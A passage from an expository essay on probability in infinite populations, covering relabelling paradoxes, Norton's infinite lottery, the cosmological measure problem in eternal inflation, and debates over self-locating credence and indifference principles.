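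1. If persons 1 and 2 exchange numbers, and so do 4 and 5, 7 and 8, and so on, A and B change places. They must therefore have the same probability. A similar exchange works for B and C, so all three groups have the same probability, p.
2. List the members of B and C together as 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and so on. Let the first member of A exchange numbers with the first person on this list, the second with the second, and so on, so that 1 swaps with 2, 4 with 3, 7 with 5 and 10 with 6. Everyone still has exactly one number, but A has changed places with the union of B and C. That union must therefore have probability p.
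3. B and C do not overlap, so by finite additivity their union has probability 2p. Hence p = 2p, and p is zero.
4. The three groups together include everyone, so 3p = 1, which contradicts step 3.

Infinitesimals do not help, because p = 2p implies p = 0 in the hyperreal numbers too. The only other solution is infinity, which is the weight the counting measure gives each group.

The proof assumes that A has a probability. Pruss (2013) states a more general theorem in *The Measure Problem*, the slides for a talk. It says that if probabilities on a countable population are unchanged by relabelling, no infinite group that leaves out infinitely many people can have a probability. Relabelling can turn any such group into any other, so if one had a probability, A, B and C would too. Only finite groups, with probability 0, and their complements, with probability 1, can have probabilities. You could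 be certain that you are not among any thousand people someone names. But if infinitely many people have blue eyes and infinitely many have brown, you would have no probability of having blue eyes.

### Norton's infinite lottery logic

In *Infinite Lottery Machines*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2018) gives up additivity instead. Norton starts from label independence, the condition that rearranging the labels leaves every truth about the chances unchanged. On a well-made roulette wheel, a croupier could peel the numbers off the pockets and stick them back in any order without making the wheel less fair. Norton thinks this condition defines a lottery that favours no outcome, whether it has 38 outcomes or infinitely many.

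Under label independence, two groups have the same chance whenever some relabelling turns one into the other. Such a relabelling exists exactly when the groups have the same size and their complements do too. This gives the following scale, with Wenmackers's informal readings.

| Group | Example in the corridor | Chance | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | "I am in no room" | V₀ | certain not to happen |
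| Exactly n people | Rooms 1 to n | Vₙ | unlikely |
| Infinitely many, leaving out infinitely many | Even rooms, or multiples of a million | V∞ | as likely as not |
| All but n people | Rooms above n | V₋ₙ | likely |
| Everyone | "I am in some room" | V₋₀ | certain |

These values can be ranked but not added up. Norton orders them by assuming that adding members to a group never lowers its chance, so V₁ is no greater than V₂, V₂ no greater than V₃, and each of these no greater than V∞. Label independence alone does not settle whether V₁ is strictly less than V₂. Norton allows a strict inequality where further facts support it, for example when each outcome corresponds to an equal volume of an infinite space. Chances within a finite group then behave like ordinary fractions, so given that you are in room 7 or room 8, each room has a chance of one half.

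Norton proposes that we expect outcomes with chance Vₙ not to happen and outcomes with chance V₋ₙ to happen. On this rule, as on de Finetti's theory, you should expect your room number to be above a trillion. Adding de Finetti's probabilities is informative for infinite groups such as the odd and even rooms, but not for finite groups, which all have probability zero. Adding Norton's chances can be informative for finite groups, but not for infinite groups that each leave out infinitely many people, since these all have the same chance.

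One consequence is that the multiples of 4 are as likely as the even numbers, although only some even numbers are multiples of 4. *Infinite Lottery Machines* defends this by pointing out that standard probability has similar cases, since a single point on a dartboard and a countable set containing it both have probability zero. Norton also argues that we cannot simply add the rule that a larger group is likelier than its parts. The odd multiples of 3 do not overlap with the even numbers or with the multiples of 4. If infinite groups that do not overlap have equal chances, the odd multiples of 3 are as likely as each of the other two groups. The even numbers and the multiples of 4 are then equally likely, which contradicts the added rule.

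Norton shows that we cannot recover ordinary probabilities by running the lottery many times and recording how often even numbers come up. In N independent draws, the chance of getting exactly n multiples of m is the same for every m above 1, because renumbering the tickets can turn the multiples of 2 into the multiples of 1,000. If even numbers tended to make up about half of the draws, multiples of 1,000 would have to as well. In a hundred draws, getting only multiples of 1,000 has the same chance as getting none.

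This answer is right for the people in the cabins. "My number is a multiple of 1,000" means that the person belongs to some infinite group, and the same description would fit a different group under another numbering. The answer is harder to accept for the corridor, where the rooms with those numbers really are a thousand doors apart.

### Which relabellings should count

Bartha credits Norton with a version of the clash between 1/4 and 1/2 that the four classes of rooms produced, but draws the opposite conclusion from it. In this version, the rearranged list begins

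1, 3, 5, 2, 9, 7, 13, 4, 17, 11, …

The people in odd places make up half of the new list, but their old numbers are 1, 5, 9 and so on, which make up a quarter of the old list. Bartha concludes that we should reject label independence, and proposes a test for which relabellings can count as symmetries. If the permitted relabellings can fit several non-overlapping copies of a group inside a smaller number of copies of it, the symmetries are incoherent. Permitting every relabelling fails the test, because the odd numbers can become 1, 5, 9 and so on, or 3, 7, 11 and so on, and these two copies fit exactly inside the original. Shifts by a fixed number of places pass, as do exchanges among finitely many people.

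Bartha therefore holds that equal likelihood depends on how a population is arranged as well as on its members. But the test does not determine which arrangement to use. Shifts along the rearranged list also pass it, and they give probability 1/2 to a group that the original shifts give 1/4. We can say that the doors in the corridor really stand in one order, but there is no reason to favour either list of the cabins.

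Wenmackers thinks Norton asks too much in requiring a fair lottery to be indifferent to all relabellings. A lottery can be fair in the weaker sense that every single ticket has the same probability. Finitely additive and infinitesimal probabilities both meet this weaker requirement, with the probabilities of infinite groups of tickets depending on further information. Wenmackers compares this to a finite lottery that we know only to be fair. We cannot say how likely each ticket is until we learn how many there are, and the sensible response is to look for the number rather than give up on probability.

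Norton replies in advance that a preferred numbering only replaces the original problem with "one we like better". That objection is fair if someone introduces a numbering just to get a probability. It is weaker when the situation already has an arrangement, such as positions in space or the order of events in time, and we have some reason to think that arrangement is relevant to which individual we are.

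### How an ordering fixes a proportion

Suppose the corridor's doors alternate between red and blue, starting with red. The red doors are the odd rooms, so their natural density is 1/2. Now someone compiles a register of the occupants by writing down the next two people with red doors, then the next one with a blue door, and repeating this forever. The rooms appear in the order

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

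Every occupant appears exactly once, with the person in room 2n at place 3n. The share of red doors in the register tends to 2/3, although no one has changed rooms and no door has changed colour. Listing nine reds for each blue would give a limit of 9/10. Putting the blues at places 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with reds everywhere else, would give a limit of 1.

If a rearrangement moves nobody more than k places, it changes the number of red doors among the first n by at most k, so the limiting proportion stays the same. In the register, the person in room 2n has moved n places, so no such k exists. A limiting proportion therefore depends only on how the population is arranged at large scales.

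The physicist Paul Steinhardt, a critic of inflation, makes the same point with a sack containing infinitely many quarters and infinitely many pennies. We can pile them up in a ratio of one to one or ten to one, and we can't learn the true mixture from either pile. Wenmackers agrees that neither method is right but does not conclude that no method is right. Both involve "peeking", because we have to see whether a coin is a penny before deciding where it goes. An acceptable method would number each coin without looking at it, for instance by drawing coins blindly from the sack.

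This rules out the two-to-one register but is difficult to apply generally. A blind draw that favours no coin in an infinite sack is the infinite lottery again, and a draw that favours the coins near the top gives a proportion that depends on how the sack was filled. It can also be hard to tell whether a rule depends on colour. The register's rule could be written as "the next two odd rooms, then the next even one", which doesn't mention colour.

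### Growing regions of space

For people scattered through space, we can use position instead of room numbers. We choose a centre and consider the people within a distance r of it who have your evidence. We then find the proportion of them with some property, such as a red door. If this proportion tends to a limit as r grows, and the limit is the same for every centre, we can use it as your probability of having that property.

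In ordinary flat space, the choice of centre for the growing spheres rarely matters. If we move the centre by a distance d, the old and new spheres of radius r differ only within a shell between radii r − d and r + d, whose volume is about 6d/r times that of the sphere. Moving the centre by a million light years changes a sphere with a radius of a billion light years by less than 1 per cent, and the effect vanishes as r grows. If the density of people is bounded and has a positive average, a proportion that has a limit from one centre has the same limit from every centre.

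However, the limit may not exist. Suppose red and blue doors occupy alternate shells around a point, each ten times as thick as the one before. The share of red doors rises and falls forever as the region grows, like the share of numbers that begin with 1. The limit can also depend on the region's shape. If everyone on one side of an infinite plane has a red door and everyone on the other side has a blue one, growing spheres around any centre give 1/2. Boxes that always extend twice as far on the red side give 2/3, though they too eventually include everyone.

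A stronger condition avoids this problem: every sufficiently large sphere, wherever it is, must contain roughly the same proportion of red doors. Any region made up of such spheres then contains roughly that proportion too. The alternating corridor meets the corresponding condition, because the number of red doors in any stretch of n rooms is within one of n/2. Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, accepts that counting people inside a very large sphere works in a homogeneous region, one that is alike throughout.

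In negatively curved space the limit does depend on the centre. The volume of a sphere there grows exponentially with its radius, so a shell of fixed thickness near the surface always contains a fixed share of the volume. Suppose a plane divides such a space into a red half and a blue half. By the standard formulas of hyperbolic geometry, the proportion of red doors tends to about 88 per cent for someone on the red side whose distance from the plane equals the curvature radius. For someone equally far into the blue side it tends to about 12 per cent, so each person concludes that their own colour is in the large majority.

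### The measure problem in cosmology

Cosmologists face the ordering problem in theories of eternal inflation, in which the early universe's rapid expansion always continues somewhere. The physicist Alan Guth, who proposed inflation in 1981, explains the mechanism in *Eternal inflation and its implications* (2007). A high-energy field drives the expansion, which stops wherever that energy drains away. In one characteristic period, a region grows about twentyfold in volume and breaks up into 20 regions that evolve separately. Random quantum fluctuations can push the field's energy back up in some of them. If each region has more than a 1/20 chance of this, the number of inflating regions grows on average, and inflation continues forever. A pocket universe forms wherever inflation stops, and ours would be one of infinitely many.

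Guth writes that "anything that can happen will happen", and infinitely many times, so the fraction of pocket universes with some property is infinity divided by infinity. He illustrates the difficulty by listing the whole numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …, an order in which the proportion of odd numbers tends to two thirds. Cosmologists call a rule for extracting probabilities from these infinities a measure, although it need not be countably additive, as a mathematical measure must be. The measure problem is that many such rules are available and no theory selects one.

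Pocket universes have no agreed order of formation, so we can't simply list them from first to last. Each one expands to fill the whole region that light from its formation can reach, so no pocket universe forms in the future of another. According to relativity, observers who move differently can then disagree about which formed first. We can impose a universal clock, but the proportions depend on which clock we choose.

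Even with a clock, there is a further choice about what to count. In *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics*, Guth describes a toy universe in which 2ⁿ pocket universes form at step n. Suppose each lasts for 100 steps, with the same number of people living in it at every step, and consider two ways of cutting the history off at some late step:

- If we count everyone who lives before the cutoff, half of all people live in the first step of their pocket universe's history and 99.9 per cent in the first ten, because most pocket universes have only just formed.
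- If we count the complete history of every pocket universe that forms before the cutoff, 1 per cent of people live in the first step and 10 per cent in the first ten.

Each method eventually includes every person exactly once, and a later cutoff doesn't bring the answers together.

With realistic numbers, the first method has absurd consequences. If the clock measures ordinary time, the number of pocket universes multiplies by about e to the power 10³⁷ every second. A civilisation like ours needs some minimum time to develop, and pocket universes that have had one second longer are rarer by the same factor. The method therefore implies that almost certainly no civilisation in our universe is even a second ahead of us. Guth takes this as a sign that the measure is wrong. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, report Max Tegmark's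 calculation that under a measure of this kind, the probability of finding the cosmic background radiation as cold as it is would be about 1 in 10 to the power 10⁵⁶. Scale-factor time, which measures how much space has expanded, gives a similar bias that is too weak to detect.

Rejecting a measure because its predictions fail is ordinary scientific practice, but it makes the measure an additional hypothesis about the world, tested along with the rest of the theory. The measure then no longer follows from ignorance about who we are.

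### A fair coin and a time cutoff

Any cutoff at a fixed time has a stranger effect, which a simplified version of an example by Guth and Vanchurin illustrates. One experiment starts at hour 0, two at hour 1, four at hour 2, and so on, doubling every hour. In each experiment, a fair coin decides which of two subjects naps for one hour and which for two. The subjects know this plan but not the result of the toss. We count all events up to just after hour 10.

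| Event | Subjects with short naps | Subjects with long naps | Share with short naps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling asleep | 2,047 | 2,047 | 50% |
| Waking from the nap | 1,023 | 511 | 67% |
| Being together again, just after two hours | 511 | 511 | 50% |

The middle row has more short naps than long ones because a short napper has woken by the cutoff if the experiment started by hour 9, but a long napper has woken only if it started by hour 8. A later cutoff gives almost the same shares. If the number of experiments grows by a factor of Z over a period equal to the difference in nap lengths, short nappers make up Z/(Z + 1) of those who have woken.

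If you are a subject and use this measure, then as you fall asleep you give probability 1/2 to having a short nap. When you wake, with no clock, you give it 2/3. If you then go back to sleep until just over two hours after the toss, you return to 1/2. You knew all along that you would wake, so you seem to learn nothing by waking. The experimenter, who stays awake, always gives probability 1/2 to your having the short nap.

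In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010), Raphael Bousso and three colleagues resolve the paradox by treating the cutoff as a real end of time. Of the 2,047 people who begin long naps, only 511 wake, because time ends while the rest are asleep. Waking up is therefore evidence that your nap was short.

Guth and Vanchurin answer that the cutoff is only a step in calculating a limit. For every N, about half the whole numbers up to N have doubles greater than N, but every whole number has a double. They explain the change from 1/2 to 2/3 as a reordering. If we list subjects in the order they fall asleep, short and long nappers alternate. If we list them in the order they wake, there are two short nappers for every long one, as with the red doors in the register. The same people are on both lists, so nobody has to disappear. This shows that the measure is consistent with endless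 time. Guth and Vanchurin do not claim that it is correct or that a subject ought to use it.

Olum argues that such changes are unacceptable and proposes two conditions on any measure. First, your probabilities should stay the same while you learn nothing, provided that nobody in your position can die or come into existence in the meantime. Second, indistinguishable people who are together should agree about events they can all observe. No measure can satisfy both conditions in the following case.

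1. Every hour a machine creates three people in a shared flat. One has a blue card in their pocket and the other two have red cards, but nobody has looked. Exactly one of the three has the blue card, so by the second condition each must give probability 1/3 to having it.
2. The occupants go to their separate rooms, and the machine silently regroups the rooms into flats for two. The two people with red cards from hour N move in with the people with blue cards from hours 2N − 1 and 2N. Everyone gets exactly one flatmate. The machine slows time in some rooms so that all the clocks agree when the doors open.
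3. Everyone knew this plan from the start, so nobody has learned anything, and by the first condition each must still give probability 1/3 to having the blue card.
4. Each flat now contains exactly one blue card, so by the second condition the probability must be 1/2.

The machine physically carries out the relabelling proof, grouping the same people first in threes and then in pairs. Guth and Vanchurin would reject the first condition. Bousso and colleagues can keep both conditions, because a universe that ends has finitely many people. If the machine stops just before its eleventh hour, it has made 30 people, ten with blue cards, and only 20 of the 30 ever get a flatmate, so meeting one is evidence. Olum replies that a finite universe needs no measure, and that not knowing how to assign probabilities in an infinite universe is no reason to think ours is finite.

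One can avoid cutting lives short by assigning probabilities first to pocket universes and then to people within each. Olum reports that cosmologists have mostly abandoned this approach. A pocket universe with an endless, nearly empty future would contain infinitely many Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form by chance fluctuation and exist only briefly. They would vastly outnumber the ordinary observers who live near its beginning.

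### Where the measure problem stands

Different measures still give conflicting predictions. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) compares four of them on whether we should expect inflation to have lasted a long time. The ordinary-time measure strongly favours long inflation if inflation eventually ends everywhere, and strongly disfavours it if inflation is eternal. Two others are nearly neutral in the eternal case. Only the fourth, the stationary measure, gives the same answer in both cases, and that answer matches the result of counting galaxies when their number is finite.

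According to *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011), inflation strictly speaking makes no testable predictions until somebody solves the measure problem. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) holds that most approaches to the problem lead to similar conclusions, but it concerns a model in which every region ends up with the same physics, which makes the problem less severe. Janssen's *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) still describes the problem as unsolved.

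Norton thinks that Guth and Steinhardt both wrongly assume that a theory without probabilities predicts nothing. On Norton's scale, a universe like ours and a universe unlike ours both have chance V∞, provided that there are infinitely many of each. That is a definite answer, though not the kind of prediction cosmologists want, and Norton sees no reason why a better one must exist.

Wenmackers considers it too early to settle for this, because physicists may yet find an order that matters. The pocket universes may also not be countable. In a 2015 paper that Wenmackers cites, Vitaly Vanchurin found that the infinite paths in a branching model of inflation correspond to the points of an interval, so length can give them a uniform distribution. This assigns probabilities to histories, and a further step is needed to assign them to people within a history.

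### An ordinary die in an infinite world

Pruss argues that the measure problem affects everyday predictions as well. Suppose you have rolled a die but not looked at it. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people with memories just like yours rolled a 1, and infinitely many rolled something else. Your probability of having rolled a 1 is your probability of belonging to the first group. If no acceptable measure exists, you have no such probability, or at best one that is the whole range from 0 to 1. All scientific observations would face the same problem, so any scientific argument for an infinite universe would undermine itself.

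Pruss gives two reasons for thinking that no measure is acceptable. One relies on the failure of conglomerability. Two people with the same evidence should not each think themselves likelier than the other to be person 7, so individuals must have equal probabilities, and conglomerability then fails. Pruss adds that this makes it worth paying to stay ignorant. In the game between Ann and Bea, suppose Ann can make a bet that pays her $1 if Bea's number is larger and costs her $1,000 if it is smaller. She would refuse it before seeing her own number, but she knows she will gladly accept it once she sees the number, whatever it is. She should therefore be willing to pay, say, $500 not to look.

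The other reason is that physical arrangement seems irrelevant to who you are. Infinitely many red balls and infinitely many blue ones lie on a table, and an angel says that one of them has your name inside. You win a million dollars if that ball is blue. You could ask the angel to put the red balls at places 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in a line, with the blue ones everywhere else, but this would not improve your chances. Pruss concludes that arrangement never affects such probabilities. But every proposed measure relies on arrangement, and a measure that ignored it would again have to be indifferent to all relabellings, which is impossible.

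The example with the balls is persuasive partly because the angel sorts them by colour, which is peeking in Wenmackers's sense. The example does not show that an arrangement made without regard to colour is equally irrelevant. Dice are a favourable case for this reply, because if the people are listed in any order fixed before they roll, the share of 1s tends to 1/6 with probability 1 by the strong law of large numbers, as Pruss grants for simple cutoffs. The same holds for growing spheres around any centre chosen in advance. To get a different share, we would have to look at the results when making the list, or use a clock in a case like the naps, where the delay before people see their results depends on what they rolled.

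Pruss has a further puzzle in which looking at the results causes trouble even for dice. Infinitely many players each roll a die without seeing the result. On each of six numbered days, the organisers, who know the results, pair up the players and put a chest in each pair's room. The chest contains the name of any player in the pair whose roll matches the day's number, and the organisers choose the pairs so that every chest contains exactly one name. This is possible because infinitely many people rolled each number. On day 1, what is the probability that a given player's name is in the chest? If it is 1/6, the two players' probabilities add up to 1/3, although exactly one of them must be named. If it is 1/2, the same reasoning applies on every day, and a player's probabilities for the six days add up to 3, although each player is named on exactly one day.

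Someone could instead rely on the die and not count people. Whichever person you are, your die had a 1/6 chance of landing on 1. If your probabilities for being each person are countably additive and don't depend on the dice, then the average of these chances, weighted by those probabilities, is exactly 1/6, whatever they are. Dorr and Arntzenius, who deny that proportions are the only basis for probabilities of this kind, could give this reply.

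Pruss's argument stipulates that you know how the results are distributed among the infinitely many people, which nobody knows about real dice. But suppose you learned the complete list of results without your place on it. The list would almost certainly contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many other numbers. If every such list would leave you with no definite probability of having rolled a 1, it is odd to be confident in 1/6 beforehand. Unequal weights on the people avoid this problem, because you would then have a definite probability after seeing any list, and these probabilities would average 1/6 across the possible lists. If everyone has equal probability, you would need an ordering of the people to keep your 1/6 after seeing the list.

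Norton's position is the most vulnerable to Pruss's argument. If the scale of chances applies to people as it does to pocket universes, "my die shows a 1" and "my die shows another number" both have chance V∞. We would then have no more reason to expect the observations that led cosmologists to inflation than to expect their opposites. Even if Pruss is right, the population might still be infinite, but nobody could have good scientific evidence that it is.

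## The probability of being one particular person

Suppose you are certain that you live in the corridor. How likely are you to be person 7, the occupant of room 7? People often confuse three answers: that being person 7 has probability zero, that it is impossible, and that it has no probability.

### Zero, impossible and undefined

If you assign probability zero to being each particular person, then by finite additivity you are certain that you are not among the first million.

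Being person 7 can have probability zero and still be possible. If it were impossible, you could rule out room 7 before opening your door. The same reasoning would rule out every other room, although you are in one of them. Someone is person 7, and that person had the same reason as you to assign probability zero to being person 7.

If being person 7 has no probability, rather than probability zero, you can't conclude that you are outside the first million, because there are no values to add up. Lecture notes from MIT conclude from countable additivity that your credences, or degrees of belief, "should remain undefined". You may still be able to make comparisons between rooms, as you can with equal weights whose total is infinite.

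Suppose someone offers to sell you a ticket for a penny that pays £1 million if you are person 7. If your probability of being person 7 is zero, the ticket is worth nothing and you should refuse. If you have no probability of being person 7, the ticket's expected value is undefined and you need some other way to decide. If you give persons 1, 2, 3 and so on the unequal probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the ticket is worth about £7,800 and you should buy it.

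### Why infinite worlds get probability zero

So far the corridor was certain to exist. Suppose instead that it is one of several possible worlds. In the framework that Dogramaci and colleagues use, its occupants' probabilities must then add up to the probability of that world. The reasoning that ruled out equal probabilities for the rooms now shows that, given Center Indifference, any world with a countably infinite number of centers has probability zero. Center Indifference gives all the centers in such a world the same probability, and by countable additivity the world's probability is their sum. If each center's probability were positive, the sum would be infinite, so every center has probability zero, and so does the world.

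The proof depends only on the number of centers in w. Anyone who accepts the premises must therefore be certain, before making any observation, that they do not live in w, and ordinary updating could not change their mind, whatever they observed.

The weaker form of Center Indifference, which covers only centers with the same evidence, gives a narrower result. If infinitely many people in w have your evidence, the probability that you are in w with that evidence is zero. The world can still have a positive probability, but all of it must go to people whose evidence only finitely many others share.

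One might reply that it is unremarkable for a single world to have probability zero. If possible worlds differ in some continuous quantity, there are uncountably many, and each may have probability zero even though the whole collection is probable. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, noticed that the same fact makes simple indifference principles too weak. In his example, a chemist will wake twice during the night and won't be able to tell the two awakenings apart. She also doesn't know the exact half-life of an element she has discovered. Every complete possibility specifies an exact half-life and so has probability zero. She therefore gives them all equal probability, as such a principle requires, even if she is certain, for no reason, that this is her second awakening.

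Weatherson's repair compares properties instead of complete possibilities. Suppose two properties occur in exactly the same worlds, at most one person in each world has each property, and those two people have indistinguishable experiences. Then having the first property and having the second should get equal probability. "Being in room 1" and "being in room 2" are properties of this kind if we consider all the possible corridors together. Since there are infinitely many rooms, their equal probabilities must each be zero, and by countable additivity the probability of living in one of these corridors is zero too.

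Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, hold that it is unreasonable to assign probability zero to there being infinitely many observers. If they are right, one of the premises must be rejected.

Two papers from 2026 avoid the choice by keeping to finite populations. In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) defend indifference, the view that you should make predictions as if someone had chosen you at random from all the observers, at particular instants, who share your beliefs about yourself and your surroundings. They set the measure problem aside, so their claims apply directly only to universes of finite volume, though they expect these claims to carry over to infinite universes once cosmologists adopt a measure. They argue, among other things, that indifference maximises the expected fraction of observers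 who predict correctly. In an infinite population that fraction depends on how we count, so we cannot use this argument to choose a measure.

Dogramaci and colleagues, who explore a bias against deceived observers, leave out infinite populations partly because including them might remove the problem that motivates the paper. If most observers with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, indifference may lead you to think you are one. But if infinitely many Boltzmann brains and infinitely many ordinary people have your evidence, it is no longer clear that "most" of these observers are brains. Dogramaci and colleagues also say that finite populations are puzzling enough.

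### Elga's argument and Weatherson's objections

Elga began the modern debate in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, and Elga concludes that he should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil. In general, Elga gives equal probability to any two centers in the same world whose experiences are indistinguishable.

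In Elga's argument, researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. Al and the duplicate both wake the next morning, and neither can tell which of the two he is.

1. If you suppose that you are Al, you should still give heads 10 per cent. So "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al".
2. Now consider a variant in which only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Elga says that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads 10 per cent.
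3. The person who wakes in the variant knows that either the coin landed heads and they are Al, or it landed tails and they are the duplicate. If you suppose the same thing in the original case, you should give the same answer. So "tails, and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al".
4. Given tails, you are therefore equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

Weatherson disputes step 2. The person who wakes in the variant learns that the coin landed heads if and only if they are Al. This links an event with a known chance to one for which they may have no definite probability. In a similar case, Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about horses, and she hears that Mack has won. Before that, she gave probability 1/6 to the die having shown 2. She now knows that the die showed 2 if and only if horse 2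 won, so her probability for a 2 should be whatever probability she gave to that horse winning, and she may not have had one.

The economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot a particular probability, but nobody has good reason to give one to a distant war. Weatherson thinks that who you are is a matter of uncertainty, and that an indifference principle derives precise guidance from mere ignorance.

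In the other objection, Dr Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan, numbers them, makes them immortal and wipes their memories every fifty years. Each also has a second number, the count of its memory wipes so far. Morgan is in the same position as the immortal occupant who has forgotten both room and date, and indifference leads her to the same failure of conglomerability. Weatherson finds conglomerability more plausible than indifference, but doesn't call this a refutation, because someone who has given up countable additivity already has a reason to reject conglomerability.

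In place of indifference, Weatherson represents your opinion by a set of probability functions and requires only that the set be symmetric between people. For the corridor, we can start with the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and include every function that assigns these weights to the rooms in some order. Rooms 7 and 8 then each have probability 1/2 on some functions, 1/4 on others, and so on. Each function is countably additive and can give the corridor any positive probability we like, so the derivation of zero doesn't apply. But the set constrains your opinion very little. For example, "My number is even" has a probability close to 0 on some of the functions and close to 1 on others.

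### Keeping indifference

The corridor is the case that Builes calls Infinite Rooms in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*. Builes states indifference conditionally: given that you are one of two particular people in the same world, each compatible with your evidence, you should assign probability 1/2 to being each of them. A scientific preference for simple hypotheses gives you no reason to think you are person 7 and not person 8, because both exist either way. Unequal probabilities also lead to a strange disagreement. Suppose you think you are probably person 7, and you know that person 8 is about to be tortured. The other person has the same evidence and reasons the same way, so each of you thinks the other is probably the one in danger.

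Builes objects to Weatherson's sets of probabilities by asking what range you should assign to being in room 1 when there are only two rooms. Any range narrower than 0 to 1 seems arbitrary. But if the range is 0 to 1, then on the usual reading you are not more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that you are in room 1, because one function in the set gives both probability 1.

Builes concludes that each room in the infinite corridor has probability zero and that countable additivity fails. Giving up countable additivity isn't enough in the framework of Dogramaci and colleagues, because they define a world's probability as the sum over its centers, and a sum of zeros is zero whether or not the axiom holds. A defender of indifference must also drop that definition, so that the corridor can have probability 1/2, for example, although every center in it has zero. The alternative is to keep the definition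 and use infinitesimals, which would give each center probability 1/(2α).

Builes also offers a fallback, Finite Center Indifference. If only finitely many centers in a world, say n, are compatible with your evidence, each has probability 1/n given that world. This principle does not cover the corridor, so it appears to permit unequal weights there. But if an attendant narrows your options to rooms 1 and 2, the principle requires 1/2 for each, while the halving weights still give room 1 a probability of 2/3. To get 1/2 for every pair of rooms the attendant might name, you would have to start with equal probabilities. Weatherson argues more generally that anyone who accepts an indifference principle whatever their evidence, and updates by conditioning, is committed to the conditional version.

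The fallback therefore suits someone who assigns no probabilities to rooms until the evidence leaves only finitely many. It is also hard to justify if one accepts Elga's argument, which compares people two at a time. The researchers could wake only the occupant of room 7 on heads and only the occupant of room 8 on tails, and the same reasoning would apply even with infinitely many other rooms.

### Are these probabilities fixed by reason?

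Emily Adlam's *Against Self-Location* argues that reason doesn't settle how to divide a world's probability among its people. Adlam distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about where you are. In the first, you might wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is. Each answer corresponds to a different possible world, and facts about your sleep make some answers likelier than others. The second, pure self-locating uncertainty, is about which of several people you are in a single world whose features are already specified. No process selected which of them you would be, so there are no chances for your probabilities to match.

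Adlam also argues that bets can't determine the probabilities. Suppose five copies of you receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and over the next year each is fed in proportion to their number. They then wake, unable to tell which copy they are, and bet on which number they have. If you want as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1. If you care more about heavier copies, it may be better for them to bet on 10. How much you value each copy's winnings determines the odds, and no further fact could show that those odds are wrong. On this view, the probabilities measure how much you care about each person.

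To turn degrees of caring into probabilities, we divide each one by the total. If someone cares equally about every occupant of the corridor, the total is infinite and the division gives no probabilities. If they care half as much about the occupant of each successive room, it does, and Adlam requires only that these probabilities be consistent. So an infinite world can still have a probability, but reason no longer determines how likely anyone is to be person 7.

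Adlam replies to Builes that disagreement between counterparts is a sign of irrationality only if there is a uniquely rational answer. That reply seems right, but Adlam's view is harder to accept when applied to experimental results. Suppose a theory implies that infinitely many people who measure some quantity get the reading you got, and infinitely many get a different one. If you may divide the theory's probability among these people however you like, your reading need not count for or against the theory. Adlam accepts that some scientific reasoning about multiverses may have to be given up.

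### Dividing a world's probability with a measure

Dorr and Arntzenius also assign probabilities to worlds first and then divide them among people, but they think some divisions are more reasonable than others. For finite worlds, they propose that your prior probability of having some property should equal the expected share of all observers' time that belongs to people with that property. They don't require countable additivity, so they can say something similar about infinite worlds.

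Dorr and Arntzenius's simplest infinite case is an endless plain with black and white houses in a chessboard pattern and one person locked in each house. They give probability 1/2 to being in a black house, because that is the limiting proportion of black houses in growing circles around any centre. Other orderings of the houses give other limits, but the rules for producing them are complicated. Dorr and Arntzenius think a reasonable prior favours simple rules, just as it favours simple laws of nature.

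They reject indifference to numbering because it would force you to give probability zero to such a world, or to your being anyone in it.

Sometimes more than one simple rule is available. In Dorr and Arntzenius's Uneven Road example, houses stand along an endless road, 100 metres apart to the west of a wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. The probability of living in the west is 100/101 if houses are counted in growing circles, but 1/2 if the same number of houses is added on each side at every step. Dorr and Arntzenius recommend a weighted average that gives simpler rules more weight. If these two rules get equal weight, the probability is about 75 per cent.

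With an averaged prior, evidence can shift the weight towards one rule. Suppose you find that your house is in the sparse eastern part. The first rule gave this a probability of about 1 per cent and the second gave it 50 per cent, so the second rule now has about 98 per cent of the weight. Cosmologists do much the same when they drop a measure that makes our observations extremely improbable and look for another. Tegmark describes this as finding the measure that nature subscribes to. Dorr and Arntzenius see no need for a fact about which measure is nature's, since the weights belong to a reasonable starting opinion and change with evidence like any other. But this opinion rests on judgements of simplicity, and careful people could disagree about those.

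The framework assigns probabilities to properties that people might have, such as living in a black house. Being in the seventh room from the entrance is also such a property, and in the corridor a rule based on limits gives it probability zero. The occupants of the drifting cabins may have no property that singles out any one of them. If so, the framework cannot assign a probability to being person 7.

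### Learning that you are person 7

If you open your door and see a 7, you learn something that had probability zero on de Finetti's theory. The ratio formula then gives 0/0 even for claims that have nothing to do with rooms, such as the claim that it is raining. Any other number would have caused the same failure, so you know beforehand that the formula will fail.

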